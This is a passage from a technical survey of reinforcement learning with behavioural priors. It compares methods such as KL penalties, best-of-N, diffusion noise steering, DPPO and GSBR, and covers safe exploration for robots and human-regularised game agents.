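| Regression | A separate policy | At a cost | At a cost |
| Support restriction | A policy limited to the prior's actions | Free | Impossible |
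| Best of N | A value function | Free among the samples | Impossible |
| Noise steering | A policy over the prior's input noise | Free | Mostly impossible |
| Bounded correction | A small change to a sampled action | Only between habits that lie close together | Free up to the bound |
| Updating a generative prior | New weights for the prior itself | Free | Free, though exploration starts near the demonstrations |

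### Copies, penalties and regression

The simplest method is to copy the prior's weights into the policy and then train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. This does not keep the agent close to the prior, so it can lose good behaviour before it finds anything better. The risk is greatest at the start, when the value estimates are poor. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, compared several ways of improving a cloned diffusion policy and often saw performance drop as soon as training began. They think the most likely cause is that the critics gave inaccurate value estimates for the prior's actions.

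A KL penalty continues to apply after the start of training, but it also penalizes the agent for dropping the prior's bad habits. If the prior reaches for the cup and the bowl equally often, reaching only for the cup adds a penalty of α ln 2, or about 0.69α, each time the choice arises. The penalty also requires the probability density of an action under the prior, which is hard to compute for diffusion and flow priors.

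Regression needs only samples. The agent draws an action b from the prior and minimises

−Q(s, a) + α‖a − b‖².

Averaged over many samples, the second term equals α times the squared distance from a to the prior's mean action, plus a constant. Like a single Gaussian prior, the penalty therefore wrongly pulls the agent towards reaching between the cup and the bowl.

Xu and colleagues tested a regression method called TD3+BC on five simulated tasks with camera images. The prior was π0.5, a large model that turns images and written instructions into robot movements. TD3+BC succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the prior, but it did worse than the prior on three of the five tasks. A method called RLT succeeded 86% of the time. It avoids the averaging by giving the policy one sampled action as input and penalising the policy's distance from that sample alone. But when the sample is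 a reach for the bowl, RLT still penalises the policy for switching to the cup.

### Choosing from what the prior offers

Support restriction lets the agent abandon actions the prior favours without penalty, but forbids actions outside the prior's support. The easiest way to apply it is best-of-N, which samples N actions from the prior and takes the one with the highest value. An action with prior probability p is among the samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than Np. No action can therefore become more than N times as likely as it is under the prior, so the KL divergence of the resulting policy from the prior can't exceed ln N.

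At the maze junction from the first section, the best turn is right, which has a prior probability of 0.05. Best-of-10 with accurate values turns right 40% of the time, compared with 42% for the KL-regularised policy with α = 1. Best-of-50 turns right 92% of the time. Increasing N therefore has a similar effect to decreasing α, but each extra draw from a diffusion prior takes several more passes through a network.

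### Steering the noise

DSRL learns to choose among the prior's actions instead of sampling them repeatedly. With a suitable sampler, a diffusion or flow prior maps a state s and noise value w to exactly one action, a = f(s, w). *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) treats the frozen prior as part of the environment. A small new policy chooses w, the prior converts it into an action, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the small policy. The designer only needs to supply noise and receive actions, without access to the prior's weights.

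Unlike the normalising flow in *Parrot*, a diffusion model may have no noise value that produces a given action, so DSRL may be unable to produce some actions.

Many noise values lead to nearly the same action, especially where the demonstrators all acted alike. DSRL takes advantage of this by training two critics. The first learns the value of actions from stored experience. To train the second, which learns the value of noise, DSRL draws random noise, runs the prior on it, and fits the critic to the first critic's estimate for the resulting action. Trying an action once then teaches the agent about all the noise values that produce it. Using two critics roughly halved the experience DSRL needed on Square, one of the Robomimic tasks. It also lets DSRL learn from old recordings, which contain actions but no noise values.

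On simulated tasks, DSRL, the method from Wagenmaker and colleagues, reached near-optimal performance with a fifth to a tenth of the samples other methods needed, or fewer. On a real robot arm putting a cube in a bowl, a prior trained on ten demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. After about 40 practice episodes, DSRL succeeded in 9. RLPD, which learns from the same demonstrations without a frozen prior, never succeeded, even when a person stepped in to correct it.

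The researchers also steered π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters. After 80 episodes, it switched on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5. On a second task, putting a spoon on a plate, its successes rose from 15 to 19. Two equally good policies would show a gap that large almost one time in five.

DSRL depends on a prior that already solves the task some of the time. On Robomimic's Can task, the researchers trained priors on recordings from experienced, adequate and inexperienced operators. DSRL learned more slowly only with the prior from inexperienced operators, and it soon caught up. Tripling the number of passes through the demonstrations made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that priors from earlier in training led to better results under reinforcement learning. The Can task may be too easy to reveal the loss of rare actions. In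 a separate test where DSRL learned from recordings alone, it matched or beat the best rival method on about half of ten tasks but scored zero on two.

*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) points out that DSRL is hard to use in practice because it trains a policy and between two and ten critics, all of which need tuning. DSRL also fails when applied directly to the largest robot models, because they generate long sequences of actions at once. π0, for example, generates 50 actions of 32 numbers each, so its noise has 1,600 dimensions. The usual workaround repeats the same noise across the whole sequence, but the prior was never trained on repeated noise. The paper proposes searching for a single noise vector and using it in every situation. This needs no new network, but the noise can no longer depend on the robot's observations.

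### Correcting the prior's actions

A residual policy adds a learned correction to a sampled action:

a = b + c · δ(s, b),

where each component of δ lies between −1 and 1 and the designer sets the scale c. With c = 0.1, the agent can adjust its grip on the cup by up to 0.1 in any direction, but it can't turn a reach for the bowl into a reach for the cup. With c = 1 it might manage both, though the prior would then offer little protection against poor corrections.

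EXPO-FT combines the two approaches by correcting several samples and taking the one with the highest estimated value. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, this raised the average success rate to 89%, compared with 83% for corrections alone and 77% for best-of-N alone. But the bound is the same everywhere, whether the prior's samples are similar or vary widely.

### Updating a generative prior

Reinforcement learning can also update the weights of a diffusion prior. Ordinary policy-gradient methods need the probability of each action, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. But the model removes noise in a series of steps, and each step is a draw from a Gaussian whose density has a simple formula. DPPO, introduced by Ren and colleagues, therefore treats each denoising step as a decision. Only the last step produces an action for the robot, but the reward that follows is credited to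 all of them. DPPO then applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits the size of each update. Retraining only the last few steps is often enough. In one set of experiments, DPPO retrained the last 10 of the priors' 20 steps.

Each step adds noise and then moves the action back towards what the demonstrators did. DPPO therefore explores around the demonstrated paths, while a Gaussian policy explores in a less structured way. Ren and colleagues warn that staying near the demonstrations can hinder learning when a task needs more aggressive exploration. They suspect this is why DPPO did slightly worse than a Gaussian policy on one furniture-assembly task.

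DPPO was the first method its developers knew of to solve Robomimic's two-armed Transport task more than half the time, and it reached over 90%. They also trained policies in simulation to attach a table leg and ran them on a real robot without further training. The DPPO policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials on the robot. A Gaussian policy trained with PPO alone succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but never on the robot, where it moved jerkily. With an added cloning loss to keep it near its prior, the Gaussian policy succeeded 53% of the time in simulation and 50% on the robot. The loss kept the movements usable but also limited what the policy could learn.

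Since 2024, researchers have worked mainly on reducing the amount of data DPPO needs. PPO learns only from the current policy's behaviour, so it discards experience after each round. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between methods. Noise steering and bounded corrections learn quickly when the prior already covers good actions, but they struggle to find new behaviour. Methods like DPPO improve the prior further but need many more trials.

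OGPO is designed to get both benefits by separating the two kinds of decision. A critic learns the value of actions from all stored experience. PPO then trains only the denoising steps, with the critic's estimate as the reward. Since generating an action takes computation but no robot time, the algorithm can produce a batch of candidate actions for any stored situation and learn from their scores. For a 300-step task with 10 denoising steps per action, DPPO must assign credit across 3,000 decisions and OGPO across 10. Patil and colleagues report that OGPO brought poor cloned policies to nearly full success without any demonstrations in the stored data. OGPO relies heavily on the critic, and they had to add several safeguards to stop the policy from exploiting the critic's errors.

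### A penalty that starts outside the prior's habits

Geometric Support Behavior Regularization (GSBR), the method of Xu and colleagues, makes mode selection free and charges for refinement according to distance. In each situation, it works as follows:

1. Draw N actions b₁, …, b_N from the prior, usually eight.
2. Find the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and set the radius r to a chosen quantile of these distances.
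3. Charge the policy nothing for an action within r of any sample. For other actions, charge α · (d − r)², where d is the distance to the nearest sample.

Suppose the prior in the post example, where demonstrators steer left at about −1 or right at about +1, gives the samples −1.1, −1.0, −0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Each sample's nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, so r is 0.1. The agent can steer anywhere from −1.2 to −0.8 or from 0.8 to 1.2 without penalty, even if it always goes right. Steering at 1.3 incurs a penalty of only 0.01α, so the agent benefits from it if its value is even slightly higher than that of steering at 1.2. The penalty for driving straight into the post is 0.64α.

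Using a quantile prevents a stray sample, far from the rest, from making the free region too large. The radius also adapts to the situation, so the free region is small where the prior's sampled actions are nearly identical. This is appropriate if the prior's confidence is justified, but if it is the false confidence that Rudner and colleagues found away from the demonstrations, the penalty will hold the agent close to a poor prediction.

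Xu and colleagues prove that their penalty approaches the exact squared distance from the prior's support as the number of samples grows. With only eight samples, a movement that the prior produces 10% of the time is missing from all of them 43% of the time, and is then penalised as unfamiliar. A flow model gives some probability to every action, so "support" here has to mean the actions that the prior is reasonably likely to produce.

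GSBR was compared with seven other methods on 19 simulated tasks, and each method was tuned separately. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Robomimic (4 tasks) | OGBench (5) | OCBench (5) | Libero (5) | All 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 44 | 0 | 41 | 49 | 33 |
| Regression to the mean (TD3+BC) | 96 | 73 | 98 | 54 | 79 |
| Regression to one sample (RLT) | 96 | 90 | 98 | 86 | 92 |
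| Bounded correction | 94 | 68 | 95 | 78 | 83 |
| Best-of-N | 86 | 69 | 88 | 66 | 77 |
| DSRL | 97 | 67 | 87 | 81 | 82 |
| Correction plus best-of-N (EXPO-FT) | 97 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 89 |
| Penalised correction plus best-of-N (DICE-RL) | 95 | 40 | 97 | 74 | 75 |
| GSBR | 98 | 99 | 99 | 85 | 95 |

Most of GSBR's lead over RLT comes from one of the OGBench tasks, which involve moving three cubes. GSBR succeeded 95% of the time on that task, RLT 58%, and no other method more than 15%. Without that task, GSBR would average about 95% and RLT about 94%.

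The difference in speed is more general. Xu and colleagues divided each method's success rate by its average episode length and expressed the result as a fraction of the best method's score on each task. GSBR averaged 0.95, about 23% higher than RLT's 0.77. On Can, for example, both succeeded almost every time, but GSBR completed 416 tasks an hour and RLT 339. On Libero, where the prior was π0.5 and the policies worked from images, GSBR roughly matched RLT's success rate and DSRL's speed.

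The free region accounts for much of the gain. Setting its radius to zero reduced GSBR's normalised speed on the cube tasks from 1.00 to 0.66, because the penalty then pulled the policy towards individual samples. Using more samples didn't help, with normalised speeds of 0.91 for 16 samples and 0.93 for 32.

Xu and colleagues chose both α and the quantile separately for each task, using an α of 3 for Square, 30 for one cube task and 1,000 for another. They report that several magnitudes of α usually work about equally well, but a wide search is impractical on a real robot. They ran each method with only three random seeds and have not tested GSBR on a physical robot.

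### A prior learned from the agent's own experience

When there are no good demonstrations, an agent can fit a prior to its own past actions. *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called EBP, which closely resembles B2PD from the previous section. Like B2PD, it uses a regression penalty to pull the policy towards the best-rated of ten generated actions.

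EBP varies this penalty during training by comparing the direction in which the critic would change the policy with the direction in which the prior would. The penalty disappears when the two directions agree closely and grows as they diverge. The prior isn't an independent check on the critic's mistakes, because the same critic picks the proposed action.

On eight standard control tasks, EBP beat TD3, the algorithm it builds on, by an average of 51% after 200,000 steps, 20% after a million and 26% after two million. On the four-legged Ant task, however, EBP scored 1,070 at 200,000 steps and TD3 scored 1,308. EBP also updates its policy twice as often as standard TD3. More frequent updates improved TD3 on three of four tasks in another simulator, but EBP still beat both versions of TD3 there, so the extra updates explain only part of its advantage. Training took 11.7 hours for EBP and 5.4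 for TD3.

### Choosing the prior strength

The closed-form solution from the first section gives a rule for choosing α in KL-regularised learning. Dividing the formula for action a by the one for action b gives

π(a)/π(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) · exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/α).

If the prior favours b, action a overtakes it when

Q(a) − Q(b) > α · ln(π₀(b)/π₀(a)).

At the maze junction, the prior probability is 0.70 for going forward and 0.05 for turning right, a ratio of 14 to 1. The natural logarithm of 14 is 2.64, so the agent is more likely to turn right than go forward only if turning right is worth over 2.64α more. Turning right is worth 3 more here, so it is the likelier choice when α is below 1.14.

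A designer can use the rule in reverse to choose α. Suppose demonstrators took an action a hundredth as often as the usual one, and the designer wants the agent to prefer it once it is worth 0.5 more. Then α should be 0.5/ln 100, or about 0.11. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, α must be too, so an α that worked on one task can't simply be copied to another with a different reward scale.

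The rule also explains how an agent can be reliable but slow. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 on success, with γ = 0.99, and normally takes 100 steps. At the start, success is worth 0.37 more than failure. If the failing action is 14 times as likely under the prior, any α below 0.14 makes the agent more likely to choose success. But finishing ten steps sooner is worth only 0.04 more, so for a shortcut that is just as unlikely under the prior, α has to be below about 0.015 to make it the likelier choice.

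For regression and GSBR, α multiplies a squared distance, so its values aren't comparable with those for a KL penalty. In GSBR, if an action is worth 1 more than the best action in the free region, the agent can move up to √(1/α) outside that region to take it before the penalty exceeds the gain. This distance is 0.58 when α is 3 and 0.03 when α is 1,000.

### Changing the strength during training

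A fixed α suits a designer who wants the prior to shape the finished agent's behaviour. If the prior is only meant to speed up learning, its influence should fade.

EBP multiplies the weight of its penalty by 0.97 every 20,000 steps, so about 5% of the original weight remains after two million steps. Factors of 0.93 and 0.95, which leave less than 1%, also worked well, but a factor of 0.99, which leaves 37%, gave noticeably worse results. Raising the initial weight from 1.0 to 1.5 also slowed the later stages of learning. Because the schedule depends only on the number of steps, the prior fades even if the agent has learned nothing yet. MIRL avoids this by lowering α as the error in its value estimates falls, and Bayesian Controller Fusion adjusts the prior's influence in each situation according to the learned policy's uncertainty.

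A designer can also set a target for the KL divergence and let the algorithm adjust α to meet it. After each round, the algorithm raises α if the measured divergence is above the target and lowers α if it is below. With a target of 0.5 nats, α at the maze junction would settle at about 1.13. If every reward were ten times larger, α would settle at about 11.3 and the policy would be the same, so the designer doesn't have to know the scale of the rewards.

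The target usually applies to an average, which can hide large departures from the prior on single steps. An average of 0.1 nats over 100 steps allows the agent to match the prior on 99 steps and diverge from it by 10 nats on the other. On that step, the agent could take, with certainty, an action to which the prior gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. If one wrong action could do harm, the designer also needs a limit on each step.

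A designer can also periodically replace the prior with a copy of the current policy, as some language model developers do. Like the alternating updates described earlier, this gradually removes the original prior's influence, even though the penalty in each round looks as strong as before. The designer should therefore keep the original prior and continue to measure the policy's divergence from it.

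### Signs that the prior is too strong or too weak

If α is too large, the divergence stays near zero and the agent's return levels off close to the prior's. The critic may keep assigning certain alternatives much higher values than the policy's usual actions without the policy shifting towards them. The simplest test is to continue training from a saved copy with a smaller α. If the return rises and stays up, the prior was limiting the agent's performance.

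If α is too small, the return often falls soon after training begins while the divergence climbs quickly. The critic's predictions may also be much higher than the returns the agent collects, which suggests that the policy has moved to actions on which the critic has little data. These problems may not be visible in a simulator. In the table-leg experiment, the Gaussian policy without a cloning loss looked better than the one with it until both ran on a real robot. An α that is too small for deployment can therefore still be larger than the value that gives the best training score.

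### Human priors in StarCraft and Minecraft

Two large projects tested human priors on problems where random exploration has little chance of success. The first was AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) cloned a policy from 971,000 recorded games by relatively strong players. The cloned policy alone ranked above 84% of human players.

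AlphaStar's agents started from this prior's weights, and a KL penalty discouraged them from departing from it throughout training. They also received extra rewards for following opening strategies sampled from human games, which kept them from all settling on the same few plans. After playing against one another in a large league, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players. In smaller-scale ablations, agents trained without human data were far weaker than agents with all of these components. Later, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on recorded games alone, and they beat AlphaStar's cloned policy about 90% of the time.

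The second project dealt with a shortage of labelled demonstrations. The internet holds many hours of Minecraft gameplay videos, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse movements. They used these logs to train a model that infers actions from video, applied it to about 70,000 hours of online footage, and trained a policy to imitate the players in the labelled footage.

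They then used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe, which can take a skilled player more than 20 minutes. The agent earned rewards for the items needed along the way. It earned almost no reward when training started from random weights, but made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes when it started from a prior that had received extra training on the early part of the game.

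This result depended on the KL penalty, which replaced the usual entropy bonus and whose weight decayed during training. Without the penalty, the agent started from the same kind of prior but never got beyond simple items such as planks and crafting tables. The researchers' explanation was that while the agent practised chopping wood, it forgot the later skills that the prior had given it, before it reached a point where they would earn a reward.

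An agent has since done part of this task without a human prior. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer, from scratch to collect diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a learned model of the game. But Dreamer chose from a short list of commands, including ready-made ones for crafting, while the Video PreTraining agent had to use the keyboard and mouse as a person does.

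## Avoiding accidents while the agent learns

AlphaStar could lose thousands of games without breaking anything, but a robot that learns by trial and error may spill water, smash a glass or damage its own arm. An accurate reward doesn't prevent this. If the designer subtracts 100 points for each broken glass, the robot will usually have to break one before the penalty affects its behaviour. The danger is greatest at the start, because a policy network with random initial weights produces more or less random movements (Zwane, 2019, *Using Mixture Density Networks to Model Continuous Action Priors*).

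A prior learned from demonstrations can help, since demonstrators rarely act erratically. How much it helps depends on whether it influences the agent's actions or only what the agent learns from them.

### Why a KL penalty gives no guarantee

A KL penalty affects the policy only through training updates. It doesn't compare each action with the prior or block it before the agent acts. If the policy starts from random weights, its first actions are random however large α is.

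Starting from a copy of the prior avoids this, but a wrong value estimate can still lead the agent into danger. Suppose the prior gives a dangerous action a probability of 0.001, and α is 0.1. The agent has never tried the action, and its critic wrongly estimates the action's value to be 0.5 higher than that of the safe alternatives. The KL-regularised solution multiplies the odds of the action by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 13%. Even an agent that copied the prior exactly would have a 63% chance of taking the action at least once in 1,000 steps.

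Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, guaranteed a bound on the accident rate by limiting the probability of every action instead of penalising the average divergence. The designer first runs the prior many times to see how often it causes an accident. After 300 runs without one, the designer can be 95% confident that the prior's accident rate is at most 1%. During training, the algorithm adjusts the policy before each action so that no action is more than c times as likely as under the prior. Any sequence of T actions is then at most cᵀ times as likely as under the prior, so the policy's accident rate is at most cᵀ times the prior's.

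With c = 1.01 and 100 steps, a limit of 1% rises to 2.7%. With c = 1.1, the limit is multiplied by about 13,800, which puts it above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is very conservative for long episodes. The bound also assumes that the environment behaves as it did in the test runs.

A more direct method is a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested this on two simulated navigation tasks. A filter that checked actions with simulated rollouts allowed no violations during training, and the agent earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered agents. A filter that relied on learned value estimates let some violations through. Building a valid filter is difficult because the designer must know in advance what leads to an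 accident.

### Bayesian Controller Fusion

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, let the prior influence each action as the agent takes it. Their prior is a hand-built controller, which they assume to be safe but inefficient. In each state, the method (BCF) works as follows:

1. The controller gives a Gaussian distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.
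2. Ten policies, which start from different random weights, each give a Gaussian of their own. The algorithm merges them into a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is large where the policies disagree.
3. The algorithm multiplies the controller's distribution by the merged one, and the agent samples its action from the result.

The product is another Gaussian, with mean

(σ₀²μ + σ²μ₀) / (σ₀² + σ²),

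which lies closer to whichever source is more certain. Suppose the controller proposes a speed of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the policies propose 0.9. If σ is 1, as it might be early in training, the combined mean is 0.34. Once σ has fallen to 0.1, it is 0.87. Control therefore passes to the learned policy separately in each kind of situation, as the policy gains confidence there.

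The designer must choose σ₀ carefully. In a navigation task, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. With much smaller values, the controller made nearly every decision, so the policies had too little data on their own actions to learn. With values above 1, the controller had so little influence that the agent learned nothing.

Rana and colleagues tested BCF on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. In the navigation task, a mobile robot had to cross an arena full of obstacles and earned a reward only near the goal. Its controller steered towards the goal and away from obstacles, but tended to oscillate and get stuck. In the other task, a seven-jointed arm had to reach a point while keeping its joints in positions from which it could easily move in any direction. Its controller simply moved the hand in a straight line.

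BCF learned faster than the alternatives and improved on the controller's performance by 116% in navigation and 282% in reaching. An earlier method by the same group, which handed over control on a fixed schedule, achieved gains of 109% and 229%. Adding a learned correction to the controller's actions gave gains of 95% and 110%. An agent with a KL penalty gained 21% in navigation and never learned the reaching task.

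There is less evidence on accidents. In one navigation experiment with a fixed start and goal, BCF trained without a collision, while every other method that used the controller collided several times. The KL-regularised agent was among those with fewer collisions, but the trade-off was a much worse final policy. Because the experiment covered only one route in one arena, it is weak evidence of how often BCF would collide elsewhere.

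The method has a weak point at the start of training. The ten networks all produced values close to zero at first, so they appeared to agree before they had learned anything. They diverged after a few updates, but a fragile robot could have an accident before then. Rana and colleagues also warn that when two proposals are confident but conflicting, BCF averages them. In the earlier example, this could mean driving straight into the post.

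A controller can speed up learning without making it safe. For example, a controller that headed for the goal and ignored obstacles was prone to collisions, but it still helped the navigation agent learn.

### Priors learned from safe behaviour

Many tasks have no reliable hand-built controller, so Zwane learned a prior from other agents. He trained 500 agents to cross a flat simulated area with potholes and kept the 138 that never entered a pothole or hit a boundary. He then trained a neural network to model these agents' actions in each position as a mixture of four Gaussians.

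A new agent used this prior to explore. At first, it sampled from the prior on 60% of its steps and followed its own policy on the rest. The prior's share fell to zero over 200 episodes. During training, the agent hit boundaries and entered potholes less often than one that explored at random, but Zwane compared only two agents of each kind. The prior could not have prevented every accident, since 40% of the early actions came from an untrained policy.

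Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that a prior trained only on safe behaviour may learn too little about danger. Unsafe actions are unlike anything in its training data, and generative models sometimes give such actions a high probability. In their tests, this happened with *Parrot*, Singh and colleagues' method for turning noise into sensible actions.

SAFER uses the same kind of model but trains it on unsafe actions as well. The core of its objective is to maximise

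ln π₀(safe action) − λ · ln π₀(unsafe action),

where λ sets how strongly training pushes unsafe actions down. The prior also receives a summary of recent camera images, because something the robot must avoid may have moved out of view. When the agent learns a new task, SAFER restricts the noise it can choose to a range around zero, where the prior's most probable actions lie. The researchers set this range so that at most 15% of the actions in it would be unsafe.

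In the tasks, which imitate the board game Operation, a simulated arm must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. A noisy script generated a million steps of practice data, labelled for success and contact. The table gives the average number of violations while agents learned six new tasks for 50,000 steps each, with the success rate in brackets.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
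|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | 2,045 (0%) | 876 (0%) | 1,055 (0%) | 2,736 (0%) | 2,188 (0%) | 756 (2%) |
| *Parrot* | 6,332 (0%) | 307 (13%) | 13 (26%) | 541 (16%) | 2,414 (34%) | 932 (6%) |
| SAFER | 610 (21%) | 51 (87%) | 10 (89%) | 455 (28%) | 1,707 (54%) | 7 (83%) |

SAFER had the fewest violations on every task, though its lead over *Parrot* on tasks 3 and 4 was much smaller than the variation between runs. *Parrot* had more violations than an agent without a prior on tasks 1, 5 and 6. The differences on tasks 5 and 6 could be chance, but on task 1 *Parrot* had three times as many. Its prior may have increased accidents by making the agent more capable, because an arm moving at random seldom reaches into the container, while a prior for reaching objects brings the arm close enough to touch the container.

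SAFER reduces violations but doesn't eliminate them. On task 5, the arm still touched the container on 3.4% of steps. Slack and colleagues prove that some range of noise produces only safe actions, but only if the prior is optimally trained. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) keeps updating its estimate of which skills are risky while the agent learns, but some of the data come from new violations.

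### Falling back on a cautious policy

A newer approach lets the agent explore until it comes close to a safety limit, then hands control to the prior. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, SOOPER. The designer limits the total cost of unsafe events in an episode. Before each action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the prior, and a margin for uncertainty. If the total reaches the limit, the prior acts instead.

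Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. If the predicted cost is 3 and the surcharge is 2, the total is 9, so the agent goes ahead. In a less familiar situation, the surcharge might be 4, which would bring the total to 11, and the prior would take over.

The policy trains inside a learned model of the environment. An episode in the model ends whenever the prior would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would have collected from that point. The agent therefore learns to look for behaviour that collects more reward than the prior without causing the prior to take over. As real data accumulate, the safety margin shrinks and the agent can go further before the prior takes over.

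Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof requires smooth dynamics, a prior that is already safe, and a model with accurate uncertainty estimates. The budget limits only the expected cost, so the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it.

On all five simulated tasks tested, SOOPER kept the highest cost at any point in training within the limit, and it earned at least as much reward as any other method that also did so. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive around three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, the car stayed within its limit throughout training and finished with about twice the prior's reward.

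Many safety results leave out accidents that happen during training. For example, *CAPSULE* (2026), which uses a different method to keep simulated robots safe, counts violations only in ten evaluation episodes after each training update. These counts measure how safe the policy has become by that point.

### Demonstrations without near-misses

Careful drivers rarely skid, so recordings of their driving contain little about how to recover from a skid. An agent that explores will eventually reach such situations, where the prior may be overconfident, as described earlier. Zwane's prior has this gap because he discarded every agent that entered a pothole, which left no examples of getting out of one. A hand-built controller can avoid the problem if it calculates its response from the current distance to an obstacle instead of from recordings.

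One remedy is to deliberately record recoveries. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) collected separate sets of demonstrations of successful work, failures, and recoveries from near-failures. They used these to train a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead and a separate recovery policy that takes over when the predicted risk is too high. On three tasks with a real robot arm, this reduced failures that needed human help during training by an average of 73.1%, and performance improved by 11.3%.

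A safety driver who takes the wheel to prevent a crash also provides an example of how to avoid one. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trains a driving model on the moments before and after such interventions, then lets it practise in simulated reconstructions of them.

An agent can also learn from its own mistakes. *RT-Safe* (2026) first trained a navigation policy on expert demonstrations, then added 120 episodes of that policy's successes and failures to the data and trained again. The resulting policy had 3.4 times fewer collisions per 100 metres than behavioural cloning, with the same success rate of 87.5%. This comparison excludes any accidents during the 120 episodes, which would matter on a real robot.

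### When the usual action becomes unsafe

Suppose demonstrators crossed a footbridge on 95% of trips and took a path on the rest, but the bridge has since collapsed. An agent that starts with their behaviour as its prior will probably fall on its first trip. Assume that a fall loses 10 points, that the routes are otherwise equally good, and that the agent now knows both routes' values exactly. With α = 1, the KL-regularised policy takes the bridge less than 0.1% of the time. With α = 4, it still takes the bridge 61% of the time, because the penalty for departing from the prior offsets much of the penalty for falling.

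Capping the probability ratio, as *SPoRt* does, could be even worse. With c = 2, the agent can take the path on at most 10% of trips, so it must attempt the bridge on at least 90%. Zwane expected a similar failure if someone rotated one of his simulated environments by 45 degrees, because his prior depends on the agent's position and would still favour the old directions.

BCF handles changes better when the robot can detect them. When Rana and colleagues moved a trained navigation agent to an unfamiliar arena, the ten policies' outputs differed more and control shifted mostly back to the controller. Performance fell to about the controller's level, then recovered as the agent learned the new layout. They also ran a simulation-trained policy in a real, cluttered office without further training. On its own, the policy crashed on both test routes. With BCF, the robot completed them in 135 and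 117 seconds, compared with 274 and 277 for the controller alone.

The controller was a good fallback because it used a laser scanner to detect obstacles wherever they were. If the floor had become slippery but looked the same to the robot's sensors, the change would not have made the ten policies disagree, and BCF would have kept relying on them.

SOOPER can handle some changes of this kind. In simulated tests, its prior was trained under different physics, and the agent still stayed within its limits as it learned the true dynamics. But its guarantee requires a prior that is safe under all the dynamics the designer considers possible, and a change beyond that range could make the fallback dangerous. Li and colleagues' system has a related limitation. As *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) notes, its failure predictor and recovery policy stay fixed while the agent learns, so they can't adapt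 if the new environment introduces a kind of failure that wasn't in the demonstrations.

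## Human-like agents and models of people

An agent that works among people needs to predict them and be predictable to them. Training for reward alone can produce an agent that does neither, even if it performs very well with copies of itself. Imitating people produces more familiar behaviour, but the imitator is often weaker than the people it copies. Several research groups have therefore used search or reinforcement learning to increase the reward while keeping the agent's policy close to one cloned from people.

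### Conventions that self-play misses

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. This works well in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, self-play in principle finds a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent. Agents have become superhuman this way without human data, including at the board game Stratego in 2025.

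In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why the guarantee fails when players have to cooperate. Many conventions may work equally well for players who share them, and people use only a few. For example, agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up with English.

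Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 otherwise. Copies of an agent can settle on either side. Now add a prior learned from people who keep right 90% of the time. If the other driver keeps right with probability p, keeping right is worth p and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so the closed-form solution gives odds of

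π(right)/π(left) = 9 · exp((2p − 1)/α).

Since the drivers are copies, π(right) must equal p. With α = 1, the only solution is p = 0.96. With α = 0.1, there is a second stable solution in which both drivers keep left more than 99.9% of the time. Agents that begin by keeping right less than about 36% of the time reach this second solution. The prior therefore determines the convention only if it is strong enough or training starts close enough to it.

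### Why imitation is weaker than the people it copies

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how chess networks trained to imitate strong players end up weaker than those players. The Maia networks learned to predict the moves of online players at different ratings. The weakest networks seemed to play better than the people they imitated, because choosing the most common move averages out individual mistakes. But as the ratings rose, the networks improved much less than the players did. The network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was clearly weaker than they were, except in very fast games. In Go, networks trained to imitate top players had reached only a middling expert level.

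A likely reason is that strong players look ahead, while the networks choose a move without planning. Jacob and colleagues therefore added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on moves that look good or to which the network gives high probability. The search approximates KL-regularised optimisation with the network as the prior, and one of its settings controls the strength of the prior.

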